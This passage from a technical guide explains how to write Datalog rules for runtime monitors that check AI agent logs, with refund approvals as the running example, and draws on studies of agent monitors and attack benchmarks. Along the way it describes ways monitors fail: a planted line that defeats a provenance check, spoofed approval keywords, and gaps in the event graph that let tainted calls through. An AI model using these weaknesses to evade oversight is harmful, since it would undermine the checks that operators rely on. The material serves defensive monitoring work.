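unspent(N, O) :- unspent(M, O), event(N), N = M + 1, not refund_at(N, O).
violation_e(N, O) :- issue_refund(N, O, _), M = N - 1, not unspent(M, O).
```

The refund at position 3 still violates this version because no approval precedes it. If two more refunds on order 17 had followed the approval, rule B would have accepted both, while this version would have accepted the first and reported the second. The program contains two `not`s and a recursion, but its violations are final because it is stratified and past-bounded.

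Monitoring tools impose a similar restriction. *SoK* (2026), a survey of host-based intrusion detection, explains that VeriMon, a formally verified monitor for temporal logic with data, accepts recursive definitions only if the recursive part refers strictly to the past. The survey uses such recursion to encode two attack patterns but leaves open whether realistic patterns need it.

A translator should check how "previously φ" is evaluated at the first event. Havelund and Roşu treat the first state as though it had lasted forever, so "previously φ" has the same value there as φ. In the Datalog rules above, "previously φ" is false at position 1 because no event comes before it. The difference matters for a monitor that starts in the middle of a run.

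This kind of recursion also uses little memory. Havelund and Roşu's monitor stores two bits for each part of the formula, one for the current event and one for the previous event, and its running time grows linearly with the length of the trace. The shop's version needs one `unspent` fact for each order with an unused approval, and it can discard the approvals.

Carrying the conclusion forward from one step to the next avoids the much harder problem of keeping the raw events and deciding which ones to delete. Ronca and colleagues call this the forgetting problem and show that it is undecidable for recursive queries in general. In their turbine example, a device that has once been at risk stays at risk, so no fixed window of recent readings is long enough.

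### Follow-ups: wait for the end, set a deadline or close a gate

Limiting the negation to past events does not work for rule C, because a refund cannot be confirmed before it happens. The rule's author has to find a later event at which the missing confirmation counts as a violation.

#### Wait for the session-end event

```
% Before (rule C)
violation_c(T, O) :- issue_refund(T, O, _), not confirmed_after(T, O).
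% After
confirmed_by_end(E, T, O) :- session_end(E), issue_refund(T, O, _),
                             send_confirmation(S, O), T < S, S < E.
violation_c_end(E, T, O) :- session_end(E), issue_refund(T, O, _), T < E,
                            not confirmed_by_end(E, T, O).
```

The new rule reports nothing in the refund run, so the false alarm at position 3 is gone. If the agent had sent no confirmation, the rule would report the violation at position 6. The requirement is unchanged, but the report comes later.

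A shorter version adds `session_end(_)` to the body of rule C. It gives the same result as long as nothing follows the session-end event. If a confirmation arrives after that event, at position 7, the violation disappears under the shorter version but remains under the dated one.

Any requirement in temporal logic over finite traces can be rewritten this way. Cimatti and colleagues cite a result, also going back to Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Zuck, that formulas about the future of a finite trace and formulas about its past can express the same requirements. Every future-time formula evaluated at a run's first event is therefore equivalent to some past-time formula evaluated at its last event. For example, "every refund is eventually confirmed" becomes "at the end, every refund has been followed by a confirmation", or G(end → ¬(¬confirmation S refund)) for a single order.

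#### Set a deadline

The shop may not want to wait that long. If it requires a confirmation within three events, the violation becomes final at the third:

```
deadline(D, T, O) :- issue_refund(T, O, _), event(D), D = T + 3.
deadline(E, T, O) :- issue_refund(T, O, _), session_end(E), T < E, E < T + 3.
confirmed_by_deadline(D, T, O) :- deadline(D, T, O), send_confirmation(S, O), T < S, S <= D.
violation_c3(D, T, O) :- deadline(D, T, O), not confirmed_by_deadline(D, T, O).
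```

Without the condition `event(D)`, the engine computes the deadline as soon as the refund appears, finds no confirmation and reports a violation at position 3, which is the same error as in rule C. The second rule handles sessions that end before three events have passed. An author who wants to excuse those sessions can leave out that rule.

In the refund run, the deadline is position 6 and the confirmation arrives at position 4, so the rule derives no violation. In a session of forty events with no confirmation, it would derive one at position 6 instead of position 40. The requirement is now stricter, because a confirmation at position 7 no longer counts.

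Deadlines in minutes need more support from the recorder. Suppose each event also has a fact `clock(P, N)`, meaning that the event at position P occurred at minute N. A ten-minute deadline has then passed if a later event occurred more than ten minutes after the refund:

```
expired(P, T, O) :- issue_refund(T, O, _), clock(T, M), clock(P, N), T < P, N > M + 10.
```

If the agent hangs right after paying, no later event arrives, and the engine never derives `expired`. Roşu's safety properties include a similar deadline, that every process must stop within 10 time units of starting. But a monitor can detect a violation only if the trace records the passing of time. The recorder therefore has to write a time event at regular intervals, say once a minute, even when nothing else happens.

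The rule should use time events from the log rather than read the system clock, because a clock reading would make the result depend on when the rule was run, and a replay of the log could give a different answer. Time events take up positions in the log, so they shorten every deadline that counts events. A program with both time deadlines and event-count deadlines should therefore count only the agent's actions toward the three-event limit.

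Clock deadlines are hard to test on public data. Kekatos and colleagues examined recorded agent runs from three benchmarks and found no timestamps in the two main ones, AgentDojo and STAC.

#### Close a gate

The third option is to leave the confirmation open but forbid something else until the agent has sent it. The shop might block the next refund, and the end of the session, while any confirmation is pending:

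```
gated(U) :- attempt_refund(U, _).
gated(U) :- attempt_close(U).
confirmed_by_gate(U, T, O) :- gated(U), issue_refund(T, O, _),
                              send_confirmation(S, O), T < S, S < U.
deny(U) :- gated(U), issue_refund(T, O, _), T < U, not confirmed_by_gate(U, T, O).
```

The recorder has to log each attempt as its own event before the tool runs. The rule then checks only events before that attempt, so it is past-bounded and a denial is final. In the refund run, the agent sends the confirmation before it tries to close the session, so the gate denies nothing. If the agent had tried to close the session without one, it would have had to send the confirmation first.

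Palumbo and colleagues apply this idea to a coding assistant. FORGE blocks `git push`, the command that publishes code changes, until a static-analysis tool and a scan for leaked secrets have checked every recent edit. This block enforces the safety requirement "no push while an edit is unscanned" rather than the open-ended follow-up "every edit is eventually scanned".

The strictest gate allows only the required tool call once the trigger has occurred. Xiao and colleagues write it as G(trigger → X tool), where X refers to the agent's next action, and ContrAgent enforces it by rejecting any other action.

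A gate is stricter than the original requirement because it rules out harmless orders of events, such as two refunds followed by two confirmations. It also can't force the agent to act. An agent that stops after the first refund never reaches the gate, and a monitor can't prevent a crash or stop a customer from closing the window. If the email service is down, the gate may keep the session open indefinitely. The gate should therefore have a backup rule that waits for the session-end event.

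#### Why nothing better is possible

Any rewritten rule that reports a missing confirmation before the session ends either changes the requirement or risks a false alarm. While the session is open, the agent can still send every outstanding confirmation, so no prefix is bad. If a rule that is monotone in the trace reports a violation early, that violation remains even if the agent later satisfies the requirement.

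The session-end event is the earliest point at which the monitor can issue a correct and permanent report, unless it can rule out a later confirmation from the agent before then.

### Decide about attempted calls

The shop may be unable to recover a refund once it is paid, so it will want a decision before the payment. Two ways of rewriting the rules make such decisions permanent and safe.

#### Require positive evidence and deny by default

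The allow rule about fraud checks let a refund through while the check was still running:

```
% Before: allow unless the fraud check has flagged the order
allow(T, O) :- attempt_refund(T, O), not flagged(O).
% After: allow only if the fraud check has cleared the order
allow(T, O) :- attempt_refund(T, O), cleared(S, O), S < T.
deny(T, O) :- attempt_refund(T, O), flagged(S, O), S < T.
```

The default decision must now be "deny", so an unfinished check no longer permits anything. If the check clears an order and later flags it, the deny rule takes precedence, because FORGE lets denials override permissions. This requirement is stricter than the old one, under which the absence of an objection was enough. The refund run contains no `cleared` event, so the monitor would deny the refund at position 3, where the old rule allowed it.

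The new allow rule has no `not`, but the system still uses negation as failure, because "deny by default" means that the monitor denies whatever it cannot show to be allowed. The denial is final only because of the comparison `S < T`. Without that comparison, a fraud check that finished later would add a permission to the record for a call the monitor had already blocked.

Palumbo and colleagues tested a policy of this kind on MALADE, a group of agents that assess whether a class of drugs is linked to a health outcome. The policy allows an agent to query the US Food and Drug Administration's drug-label database only if the agent's causal history contains an approval and the user has the right role. The agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials without enforcement and none with it, and all 15 answers were still correct. Enforcement increased the average trial time from 59.4 to 67.3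 seconds, because a blocked agent had to obtain the approval and try again.

Denying by default works well only if the record contains the evidence the rules check for. Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded AgentDojo runs against rules that require an earlier approval. The traces contain no approvals, so the rules flagged every action of a risky type. They fired on 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also on 29.3% of the harmless runs overall and 79.2% of the harmless runs in the banking tasks. An organization that denies by default before it logs approvals will block much of its own legitimate work.

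False evidence is also a danger. Kekatos and colleagues identified approvals by keywords, and their first version matched "ack" inside the names of unrelated Slack tools. In a separate test, a single planted line defeated a simple check on where data came from in 94% to 99% of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Accepting the data only from the lookup that produced it prevented this without reducing detection. The shop should accept `cleared` only from the fraud check itself, never from text that the agent or a customer can write.

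#### Give each attempt its own verdict

A denial that concerns a whole order has to disappear before the agent can try again. A denial that concerns one attempt doesn't:

```
% Before
deny(O) :- attempt_refund(_, O), not approved(O).
% After
approved_at(T, O) :- attempt_refund(T, O), approval(S, O), S < T.
deny(T, O) :- attempt_refund(T, O), not approved_at(T, O).
```

If the monitor blocks the first attempt, the refund run takes a different course:

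| Position | Event | Denials under the old rule | Denials under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Refund request, order lookup | none | none |
| 3 | The agent attempts the refund | order 17 | attempt 3 |
| 4 | The approval arrives | none | attempt 3 |
| 5 | The agent attempts the refund again | none | attempt 3 |
| 6 | The refund goes out | none | attempt 3 |

Both rules allow the second attempt, but under the old rule the final log contains no sign that the agent tried to pay without approval. The new rule applies rule B's requirement to attempts instead of completed refunds.

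FORGE waits until the engine has received everything in a call's causal history, then evaluates the policy on the database as it stands when the call is about to run. Its policies can also limit the scope of an approval. In MALADE, each new delegation to the agent that handles database queries starts a new session and needs a fresh approval, which accounts for the 40 denials in the 15 enforced trials.

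Whether agents recover from a denial depends on the agent. On the τ²-Bench airline tasks, FORGE blocked at least one call in 33 combinations of task and model, and the average success rate on these was 31.1 percentage points higher with FORGE than without it. In the retail tasks, the gain was 8.3 points. But Xiao and colleagues saw success on permitted tasks fall from 90% to 83% in healthcare, one of their seven customer-service domains. The agent received the message about the blocked call and could have retried, but did not.

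ContrAgent removes a rejected call from the trace it monitors. This makes sense for requirements on what the agent did, because a blocked refund was never issued. In a Datalog log, though, deleting the attempt would break the assumption that the recorder only adds facts, and would also remove the denial that the attempt triggered. Using separate predicates, `attempt_refund` for the attempt and `issue_refund` for the payment, solves this problem because a blocked attempt stays in the log without counting as a refund.

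### Store violations permanently

The remaining option is to leave the rule alone and never delete an alert. Many shops would do this outside Datalog, with a table that only receives new rows. Written as rules, with `stored(N, T, O)` for an alert that is in the table at position N, it looks like this for rule C:

```
confirmed_by_now(N, T, O) :- event(N), issue_refund(T, O, _),
                             send_confirmation(S, O), T < S, S <= N.
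violated_at(N, T, O) :- event(N), issue_refund(T, O, _), T <= N,
                        not confirmed_by_now(N, T, O).
stored(N, T, O) :- violated_at(N, T, O).
stored(N, T, O) :- stored(M, T, O), event(N), N = M + 1.
```

The last line copies each alert forward, just as Ronca and colleagues' turbine program keeps a device at risk. The rewritten program is past-bounded, so by the proof above it never retracts a violation. But it is useless, because it flags every refund, whether or not the agent confirms it. At position 3 the refund has no later confirmation, so the engine stores an alert, and the confirmation at position 4 can't remove it. The same happens with every refund, because its confirmation always comes later.

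Monotonicity guarantees that a violation, once reported, is never withdrawn, but the violation may still be wrong. If a rule stores every violation permanently to stop alerts from appearing and then disappearing, it will pass any check for retractions, yet it will be a worse rule because it keeps false violations that it would previously have withdrawn.

With rule A, the engine stores an alert if the order has no approval at the moment of the refund, and a later approval doesn't remove it. The stored alerts match rule B's verdicts exactly, provided that the shop evaluates rule A after every event. If it evaluates only at positions 2 and 5, rule A produces no alert either time and the table stays empty. Rule B is safer because its result doesn't depend on when the shop evaluates it.

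Storing violations is useful once they are final. A shop that deletes old events to save space should first store the final violations that depend on those events, since the engine can't derive these violations after the events are gone.

### Which rewriting to choose

| Rewriting | Result in the refund run | Effect on the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Bound the negation to the past (rule A) | violation from position 3 on | same requirement if approval had to come first, otherwise stricter |
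| Wait for the session-end event (rule C) | no violation | same requirement, reported later |
| Deadline of three events (rule C) | no violation | stricter, reported when the deadline passes |
| Gate on the next refund or the end (rule C) | no denial | stricter about order, and silent if the agent just stops |
| Positive evidence, deny by default | refund denied for lack of clearance | stricter, since silence no longer permits anything |
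| One verdict per attempt | first attempt denied for good, retry allowed after approval | same as rule B, applied before the payment |
| Permanent storage | false violation from position 3 on for rule C | flags every refund under rule C, equals rule B for rule A |

For irreversible actions, the shop should combine negation limited to past events, positive evidence and a verdict for each attempt. Kekatos and colleagues replayed 1,931 successful attacks. Some rule fired before the final harmful call in 52% of them, and only at that call in another 18%. A monitor that checks attempted calls could still block the final call in that 18%, but one that reads the log after each call would be too late. These figures come from recordings, so they don't show what the agents would have done after a block.

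Every follow-up should have a rule that waits for the session-end event, because only that rule preserves the original requirement. A deadline is worth adding if the team can name one it would enforce, because an arbitrary limit only produces violations that nobody cares about. A gate suits cases where the next step makes the omission worse, such as publishing code that no tool has scanned.

The session-end rule is much less useful in long sessions, because it may report a violation days after the refund. Deadlines work better there, with time events in the record to show when they pass. The shop can also log an event that closes each order and use it instead of the session-end event, as long as no confirmation is allowed after it. For conditions on the distant past, defining "since" and "once" recursively lets the engine keep a few current facts instead of the whole log.

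## Establishing that an event did not happen

Rule B is past-bounded, so nothing that happens after position 3 can change its verdict on the refund there. But the verdict can still be wrong. If a supervisor approved order 17 before the payment and the record lacks that approval, rule B permanently reports a violation that never took place.

An approval can be missing because its record has not arrived yet, because only another agent knows about it, or because nobody recorded it. Waiting helps if the record is late, but not if it was never made. With several agents, the shop first has to decide whether an approval counts if the paying agent did not know about it.

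### Records that arrive late

FORGE deals with late records by delaying the check. Palumbo and colleagues divide the work between two services. An observability service keeps the *event graph*, in which every message, tool call and tool result is a node. An edge runs from each event to any later event that may depend on it. A reference monitor decides whether to allow each attempted call. Because the services run separately, the monitor's copy of the graph may lack an approval that the agent has just read.

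For each attempted call, the monitor takes these steps:

1. It finds the message that led to the call, such as the model output that requested the refund.
2. It waits until the policy engine has received that message and every event from which a chain of edges leads to it. This set is the call's *backward slice*.
3. It builds a database from the call's tool and arguments, the user's verified identity and roles, and the graph.
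4. It evaluates the policy on that database.
5. It blocks or releases the call according to the derived `Deny` and `Allow` facts and the operator's default, and explains any denial to the agent.

For step 2, the observability service numbers its updates to the graph in increasing order. Each request for a decision carries the number of an update by which the service had registered the whole backward slice. The engine runs as a pool of workers, each with its own copy of the graph. If a request carries the number 1,043 and a worker has only applied updates through 1,040, the worker waits to answer until it has applied update 1,043.

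The wait is short because every event in the slice has already happened and has a number. The monitor never waits for an approval that the supervisor has not yet given, so `not HasApproval(a)` is evaluated over a fixed set of past events. On the τ²-Bench airline tasks with 32 agents running at once, the median decision took 0.19 milliseconds at the monitor, including synchronisation and queueing.

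The numbering works only if the instrumentation registers an event before anything can use it. Palumbo and colleagues describe a case where this fails because a method starts several tasks in parallel and one of them emits a message that the instrumentation does not cover. The monitor may then evaluate the policy on an incomplete graph. It would block a legitimate refund if the approval were missing from the graph, and allow a tainted email if an edge from an untrusted web page were missing. The printed algorithm also has no branch for an update that never arrives, so the operator should decide beforehand what the monitor does in that case, and denying is the safer choice for payments.

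#### Punctuation and watermarks

FORGE can number its updates because one service receives them all. If approvals and refunds come from separate systems, the monitor needs to know how complete each system's records are. Stream-processing systems use two kinds of marker for this. A *punctuation* means that no more records of a given kind will arrive, such as approvals of order 17. A *watermark* means that no more records with a timestamp up to a given moment will arrive. A session-end event is a punctuation that covers every kind of event.

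Suppose the first argument of each fact is now a clock time in seconds, and the approval system regularly writes `complete_to(approvals, W)` once it has delivered every approval up to second W. Rule B can wait for that marker:

```
settled(T, O) :- issue_refund(T, O, _), complete_to(approvals, W), W >= T.
violation_b(T, O) :- settled(T, O), not approved_before(T, O).
```

A refund at second 3 gets no verdict until a watermark of 3 or later arrives. After that, no approval from before second 3 can appear, so a violation verdict is final even if the two systems' records reach the monitor out of order. The rule assumes that the two systems' clocks agree. If the approval system's clock runs two seconds fast, an approval given one second before the refund is timestamped one second after it and looks late.

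A stream that delivers its records in time order needs no separate markers, because each record serves as a watermark for everything before it. Zaniolo, a co-author of the theorem on nonblocking operators, built his language Streamlog (2012) on this idea, which he called the *progressive closing world assumption*. Once a record with timestamp T has arrived, the engine may assume that an earlier event did not happen if it cannot derive that event from the records received so far. According to *Towards Ideal Semantics for Analyzing Stream Reasoning* (2015), Streamlog restricts how rules refer to time so that `not` applies only where the closed-world assumption is safe, which allows `not` even in recursive rules.

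Rule B fits this assumption exactly because it covers a period that is complete once the refund is recorded. Rule C covers the period after the refund, which is not yet complete at that point.

With two streams, the refund's arrival closes only the refund stream. The approval stream stays open until its next record, which may not arrive for hours. The approval system therefore has to send watermarks at regular intervals, even when nobody approves anything. Streamlog has a related restriction because, as Ronca and colleagues point out, it derives facts only for time points that occur in the data.

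#### How long to wait

Few systems can guarantee a watermark. A supervisor may approve an order on a phone without reception, and the approval may not reach the record until an hour later. So the operator often picks a delay of L seconds and treats the record as complete up to L seconds ago.

Suppose the supervisor approves at time S, the agent pays at a later time T, and the approval's record takes d seconds to reach the monitor. The record arrives at S + d and the monitor gives its verdict at T + L. The verdict is a false violation exactly when

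d > (T − S) + L.

The gap between approval and payment therefore gives the approval record more time to arrive. If the agent pays ten seconds after the approval, the record has those ten seconds in addition to L. The share of approved refunds with a false violation thus cannot exceed the share whose approval records take longer than L. If 1 record in 1,000 takes longer than five seconds, a shop that waits five seconds and makes 10,000 approved refunds a day gets at most about ten false violations a day. A longer wait reduces that number but delays every verdict.

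The right delay depends on whether a payment has to wait for the verdict. A check before the payment holds up a customer, so it should use a short delay and let a blocked agent try again. An audit after the payment can wait until the next morning. Both use the same rule, so the shop can run it twice with different delays. The shop should also count the records that arrive behind the watermark to measure how often L was too short.

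An engine can track cases that are not yet settled. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues extend their hypothetical answers to rules with `not` by making each negated condition a separate query and tracking that query's possible answers too.

### Approvals that only another agent knows about

Suppose a support agent handles refunds and a second agent, on another machine, handles approvals for the supervisor. A central log receives events from both.

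| Log position | Agent | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Support | The customer asks for a refund on order 17 |
| 2 | Approvals | The agent records an approval and sends a message about it |
| 3 | Support | The agent issues the refund |
| 4 | Support | The message about the approval arrives |

Rule B reports no violation, because the log has an approval at position 2. But the support agent paid before it knew of any approval. A slightly slower network connection would have swapped the entries at positions 2 and 3, and rule B would have reported a violation even though both agents had done the same things.

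Palumbo and colleagues avoid this dependence on logging order by using a *happens-before* relation. One event happens before another if the same agent produced both in that order, if the second event's producer had already received the first as a message, or if the first is a tool call and the second is or uses its result. The relation also holds between events linked by a chain of such steps. An event's *causal past* is everything that happens before it. Two events are *concurrent* if neither is in the other's causal past, as with the approval and the refund here.

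In Datalog, the causal version of rule B follows the edges of the event graph:

```
before(D, E) :- depends_on(E, D).
before(D, E) :- depends_on(E, X), before(D, X).
approved_in_past(T, O) :- issue_refund(T, O, _), approval(S, O), before(S, T).
violation_p(T, O) :- issue_refund(T, O, _), not approved_in_past(T, O).
```

This rule reports a violation for the refund in either logging order. The violation is final because an event's causal past is complete when the event occurs. The message at position 4 puts the approval in the causal past of the support agent's later events, but not in that of the refund.

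Which rule to use depends on the purpose of the check. If an accountant wants to know whether the shop had authorised the payment when the money left, the approval counts and rule B is right, provided the clocks are reliable. If an operator wants to know whether the agent checks for approval before it pays, the approval doesn't count. An agent that pays without having seen an approval would presumably have paid even if there were none, so a live check should use the causal rule.

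FORGE's graph tends to include too much in an event's causal past. It records a model's output as depending on every message in the history the model received, and a user's message as depending on the latest message in that user's view of the conversation. Palumbo and colleagues call the latter a convention rather than a true causal claim. If the graph has no path from an approval to a refund, and no edges are missing, the agent issued the refund without having seen the approval, but a path doesn't show that the agent took the approval into account.

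*A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (Leucker, 2025) argues for writing requirements on concurrent systems so that the order of independent actions cannot matter. Its monitor gives the same three-valued verdict for every order in which a log could have recorded those actions. The monitor can become very large, since no fixed tower of exponentials bounds its size as "until" operators are nested more deeply.

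#### A logic for what an agent has heard

*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) defines a logic that lets agents check such conditions without a central log. The logic has the past-time operators "previously" and "since", and an operator @A(φ), which means that φ held at the latest event of agent A in the current event's causal past. An agent evaluates the condition itself when it chooses its next step.

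In his example, one agent tests a code change, another scans it for security problems, and a third, the Committer, decides whether to merge it. The Committer may merge if the change passed both the tests and the security scan, the Committer knows of no later failure in either, and both results concern the current version.

Each agent's monitor keeps a *vector clock*, which counts how many of each agent's events it has information about. Each message carries the sender's counts and its latest values for the monitored conditions. The receiver's monitor compares the counts agent by agent and copies the values wherever the message's count is higher. It then adds one to its own agent's count for the receipt. If an older message arrives late, its counts are no higher than those already stored, so it cannot overwrite newer values. Bollig gives a machine-checked proof that each agent's locally computed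 value is correct for its causal past. For the merge condition, the monitor took about 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a separate scaling test, going from 2 agents to 32 raised the added data from 1.1 to 17 kilobytes.

The example also shows that a causal condition can hold even when the event it rules out has already happened. Suppose a further test has failed, but the message about it is still in transit when the Committer decides. "No later failure" holds for the events the Committer has heard about, so the merge goes ahead. A monitor with a log ordered by sending time would have blocked it. Bollig's condition correctly describes what the Committer could have known, but the merged code is still broken. Before a step that is hard to undo, the Committer should ask the testing agent for its current status and wait for the reply, which brings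 every event at that agent before the reply into the Committer's causal past.

Negation causes a further problem when an agent has sent nothing yet. A statement about such an agent is false in Bollig's logic, so its negation is true. "It is not the case that the security agent's latest status is critical" therefore holds before the security scan has begun. A negated condition about another agent should include the logic's Seen test, which checks whether any event of that agent is in the causal past. Requiring the status "cleared" is safer still, because a scan that has started but not finished also passes Seen.

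It is also easy to apply a condition to the wrong agent's history. Bollig had a coding agent write conditions from short descriptions, with three attempts at each of two tasks. In one attempt at the harder task, the coding agent first applied "since" to the deciding agent's history instead of the history of the agent whose status mattered, but its own tests exposed the mistake.

### Events that nobody recorded

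Waiting does not help if the record will never contain the event. Kekatos and colleagues show how this affects approval rules. They checked their five rules against the AgentDojo runs discussed earlier and two other public collections, STAC and R-Judge. STAC contains attacks built from tool calls that look harmless individually, and R-Judge contains agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe.

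| Collection | Attacks or unsafe records flagged | Harmless runs or safe records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | the collection has none |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

Kekatos and colleagues write in their abstract that they replayed all three collections through MonPoly, a monitor for temporal logic with data and time limits. In the body of the paper, they describe running MonPoly only on STAC and a few small logs, most written for the purpose. The AgentDojo figures apparently come from their own checker. The discrepancy probably matters little, since that checker, MonPoly and two other monitors flagged the same 347 attacks on STAC.

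A larger problem is that the AgentDojo runs contain no approvals, so a list of risky tool names would give the same verdicts. This explains why detection and false alarms rise together. In the banking tasks, where both the attacks and the assigned work involve moving money, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also most of the harmless runs. In the travel tasks, they flagged only 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of harmless runs.

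The early warnings need the same caution. Some rule fired before the final harmful call in 52% of successful AgentDojo attacks, with a median lead of one tool call. These warnings meant only that the agent had already made some other call of a risky type. In 29.9% of the attacks, no rule fired at all.

The runs contain almost no approvals for better log parsing to find. An AgentDojo run has a single user message, which sets the task, so the user cannot approve anything later. STAC runs have later user turns, but only 3 of 483 contain a user's permission before the harmful step. As a control, Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose agents must ask before they change anything. In 52.5% of these runs, the user gave explicit permission before a change. A rule about missing approvals could therefore distinguish between τ-bench runs, but the benchmark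 has no attacks on which to test it.

If the record would normally contain an event, its absence is evidence that the event did not happen. In the banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the condition "no earlier approval" with "the payee never appeared in earlier account data", since the runs do record account data. For the payment rule alone, the share of harmless runs flagged fell from 44% to 24%, while detection fell from 79.2% to 70%. There were only 25 harmless banking runs, but across all the models in the collection, the change removed a false alarm from 75 of 700 harmless runs and added none.

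The team also proposes a format for future traces that gives every event twelve fields: timestamp, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval identifier, session identifier, the state before and after, and the trust domain. An author can use the approval identifier to tie an approval to one payment. But no field records whether the approval log was working at the time, so an empty approval field could still mean either that there was no approval or that the approval wasn't recorded.

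#### How much a missing record proves

The more complete a log is, the more strongly a missing approval record indicates that no approval was given. Suppose the log records a share r of the approvals that supervisors give and never records a false one. A missing record is certain if there was no approval and has probability 1 − r if there was one. A missing record is therefore 1/(1 − r) times as likely without an approval as with one. This ratio is 10 for a log that records 90% of approvals and 100 for one that records 99%.

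Even a ratio of 10 is too low if most refunds are approved. Suppose 20 of 1,000 refunds have no approval. If the log records 90% of approvals, it also lacks records for 98 of the 980 approved refunds, so rule B reports 118 violations, of which only 20 (17%) are real. If it records 99%, it misses about 10 approvals, and two thirds of the reported violations are real. Before acting on such reports, a shop should measure r, for example by comparing the log with the supervisors' own files for one week. A record that outsiders can write to is weak evidence of whether an event happened.

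#### Positive evidence of absence

The shop can record evidence that an order was not approved instead of inferring it from a missing approval event. If the monitor queries the approval service about order 17 just before the payment and the service returns "not approved", the recorder can log that response as an event. A rule that requires this event needs no `not`, so later events cannot retract its conclusion.

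Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, build this distinction into the logic. Standard monitors treat a statement that is absent from an event as false. In the paper's example, a rover inspects barrels of nuclear waste with a camera. If an event does not mention a cut in the barrel, a standard monitor treats the barrel as intact, although the camera may not have been able to distinguish a cut from a rust stain. Ferrando and Malvone replace each statement with two, one for "known to be true" and one for "known to be false", and an event may contain neither.

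A search can also establish absence, but only if it was complete. Suppose the agent searches the approval service for order 17 and receives the results page by page. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Memory*, list treating one page as all the orders among twelve typical errors of agents that share a memory. The rules below accept a search only if the agent received every page up to the one that the service marks as the last:

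```
read_to(Q, 1) :- page(Q, 1).
read_to(Q, P) :- read_to(Q, M), page(Q, P), P = M + 1.
searched(Q, O) :- search(Q, O), last_page(Q, N), read_to(Q, N).
none_found(Q, O) :- searched(Q, O), not hit(Q, O).
```

`hit(Q, O)` means that some page of search Q lists an approval of order O. The recorder writes each page's hits together with the page. Checking "every page" would normally require a negation, but the recursion in `read_to` avoids it. The one remaining `not` is safe because no further page can arrive once `searched` holds.

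An agent that reads every page of the search results can still miss an entry if the service doesn't take all the pages from one snapshot. If someone deletes an entry between page reads, another entry can move from an unread page to one the agent has already read. Even with a single snapshot, a search that finished a minute before the refund can't show whether an entry was added during that minute.

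#### Monitors that return "unknown"

Yu and colleagues make complete observation a condition of every violation. In their example, a purchasing agent learns that someone has revoked an approval and must cancel the order by a deadline. If the log contains no cancellation, either the agent did not cancel or the log did not cover the channel through which it did. The verdict is "violation" only if a problem exists, the duty to respond is due, the log fully covers the relevant period, and no valid response is in it. Full coverage means that

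- the log captured the relevant channels and the dependencies between events;
- the order of events is reliable, and it is clear which agent could see what;
- the deadline is known, and recording continued until then.

A logged cancellation that took effect on time and lasted proves that the agent did its duty, even if other records are missing. Only the claim that no cancellation happened requires full coverage. If coverage is incomplete and the log shows no timely, lasting cancellation, the verdict is "undetermined".

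To test how often a verdict depends on such evidence, Yu and colleagues took 398 pairs of runs in which one run fulfilled a duty and the other violated it. They then removed one kind of evidence from each pair, such as proof that an agent received a message or that a repair lasted. In 328 pairs, the two records became identical, so no judge could have told the runs apart. The share is high partly because they chose what to remove, but the stored contents of the shared memory remained accurate throughout. In 360 ordinary logs, annotators found 43 violations and left 29 cases undetermined.

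Rule B needs one more line to report such cases:

```
unknown_b(T, O) :- issue_refund(T, O, _), not settled(T, O), not approved_before(T, O).
```

The verdict on the refund is unknown while the shop waits for a watermark, and stays unknown if the watermark never arrives. After an outage, the approval system must not write a watermark that covers the gap until it has recovered the lost records. If it can't recover them, a single watermark could not move past the gap, and the verdict on every later refund would be unknown too. The system should then declare the intervals for which its records are complete, so that verdicts stay unknown only for orders that were open during the outage.

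Sometimes a record contains all the events but not their exact order. *Runtime Verification of Traces under Recording Uncertainty* (Wang, Ayoub and colleagues) studies a recorder for medical devices that saves its data in batches and loses some of the order within each batch. If one value changes once and another changes three times in the same batch, there are four possible orders. The paper's monitor returns "true" only if a requirement holds in every order that fits the record, and "false" only if it fails in every such order. Because the monitor uses truth tables to combine verdicts, it sometimes returns "undecided" even when all the possible orders give the same result. Similarly, if a shop's log is precise only to the second and shows an approval and a refund in the same second, "unknown" is the right verdict.

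### Sessions that crash, resume or never end

The rule that waits for the session-end event never reports anything if the agent crashes after the refund. *Causal-Temporal Event Graphs* (2026) presents a format for recording agent runs that stays well formed when part of an execution fails, but a well-formed record does not show whether the run is over. Yu and colleagues point out that the log may also be missing events from before recording stopped.

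A timeout cannot establish that a session is over, because a monitor cannot distinguish a crashed agent from a slow one by its silence. Many operators would still treat a session as over after an hour without events. If the agent then resumes after 61 minutes and sends the confirmation, the violation reported at 60 minutes was wrong. The timeout establishes only that no event occurred for an hour. That conclusion is past-bounded and therefore final, provided that the recorder writes time events.

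The operator can make the conclusion true by acting on it. A timeout may stand in for a session-end event if the operator does the following, in this order:

1. Withdraw the agent's access to its tools, so that it can't start any new call.
2. Wait for the results of calls already under way. The email service may still send a confirmation that the agent requested before the cut-off.
3. Wait until the watermark of every system that supplies records has passed the cut-off.
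4. Write the session-end event, with the timeout as its reason, and reject any later event for that session.

After step 4, the trace can't be extended, so every verdict on it is final. If step 2 or 3 can't finish, the missing confirmation should stay "unknown".

Some sessions resume after a break, such as when a customer returns the next day. If the shop expects this, the recorder should log a pause, which leaves the confirmation pending. If the session has already ended, the shop can open a new one and copy the unfinished obligation into it. A confirmation in the new session then fulfills the copied obligation, but the old session keeps its violation because it ended without a confirmation. The shop also has to decide whether approvals carry over. If an approval is valid for only one session, as in MALADE, an agent that resumes in a new session has to ask again.

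What the recorder should write depends on what stopped:

| What happened | What the recorder should write | Unconfirmed refund |
|---|---|---|
| The agent crashed and will not return | a session-end event, after the four steps | violation |
| The agent stopped and may resume | a pause | pending |
| The agent runs as a permanent service | an event that closes each order | violation when the order closes |
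| The recorder crashed and the agent kept working | the interval without records | unknown, unless the shop recovers the records |

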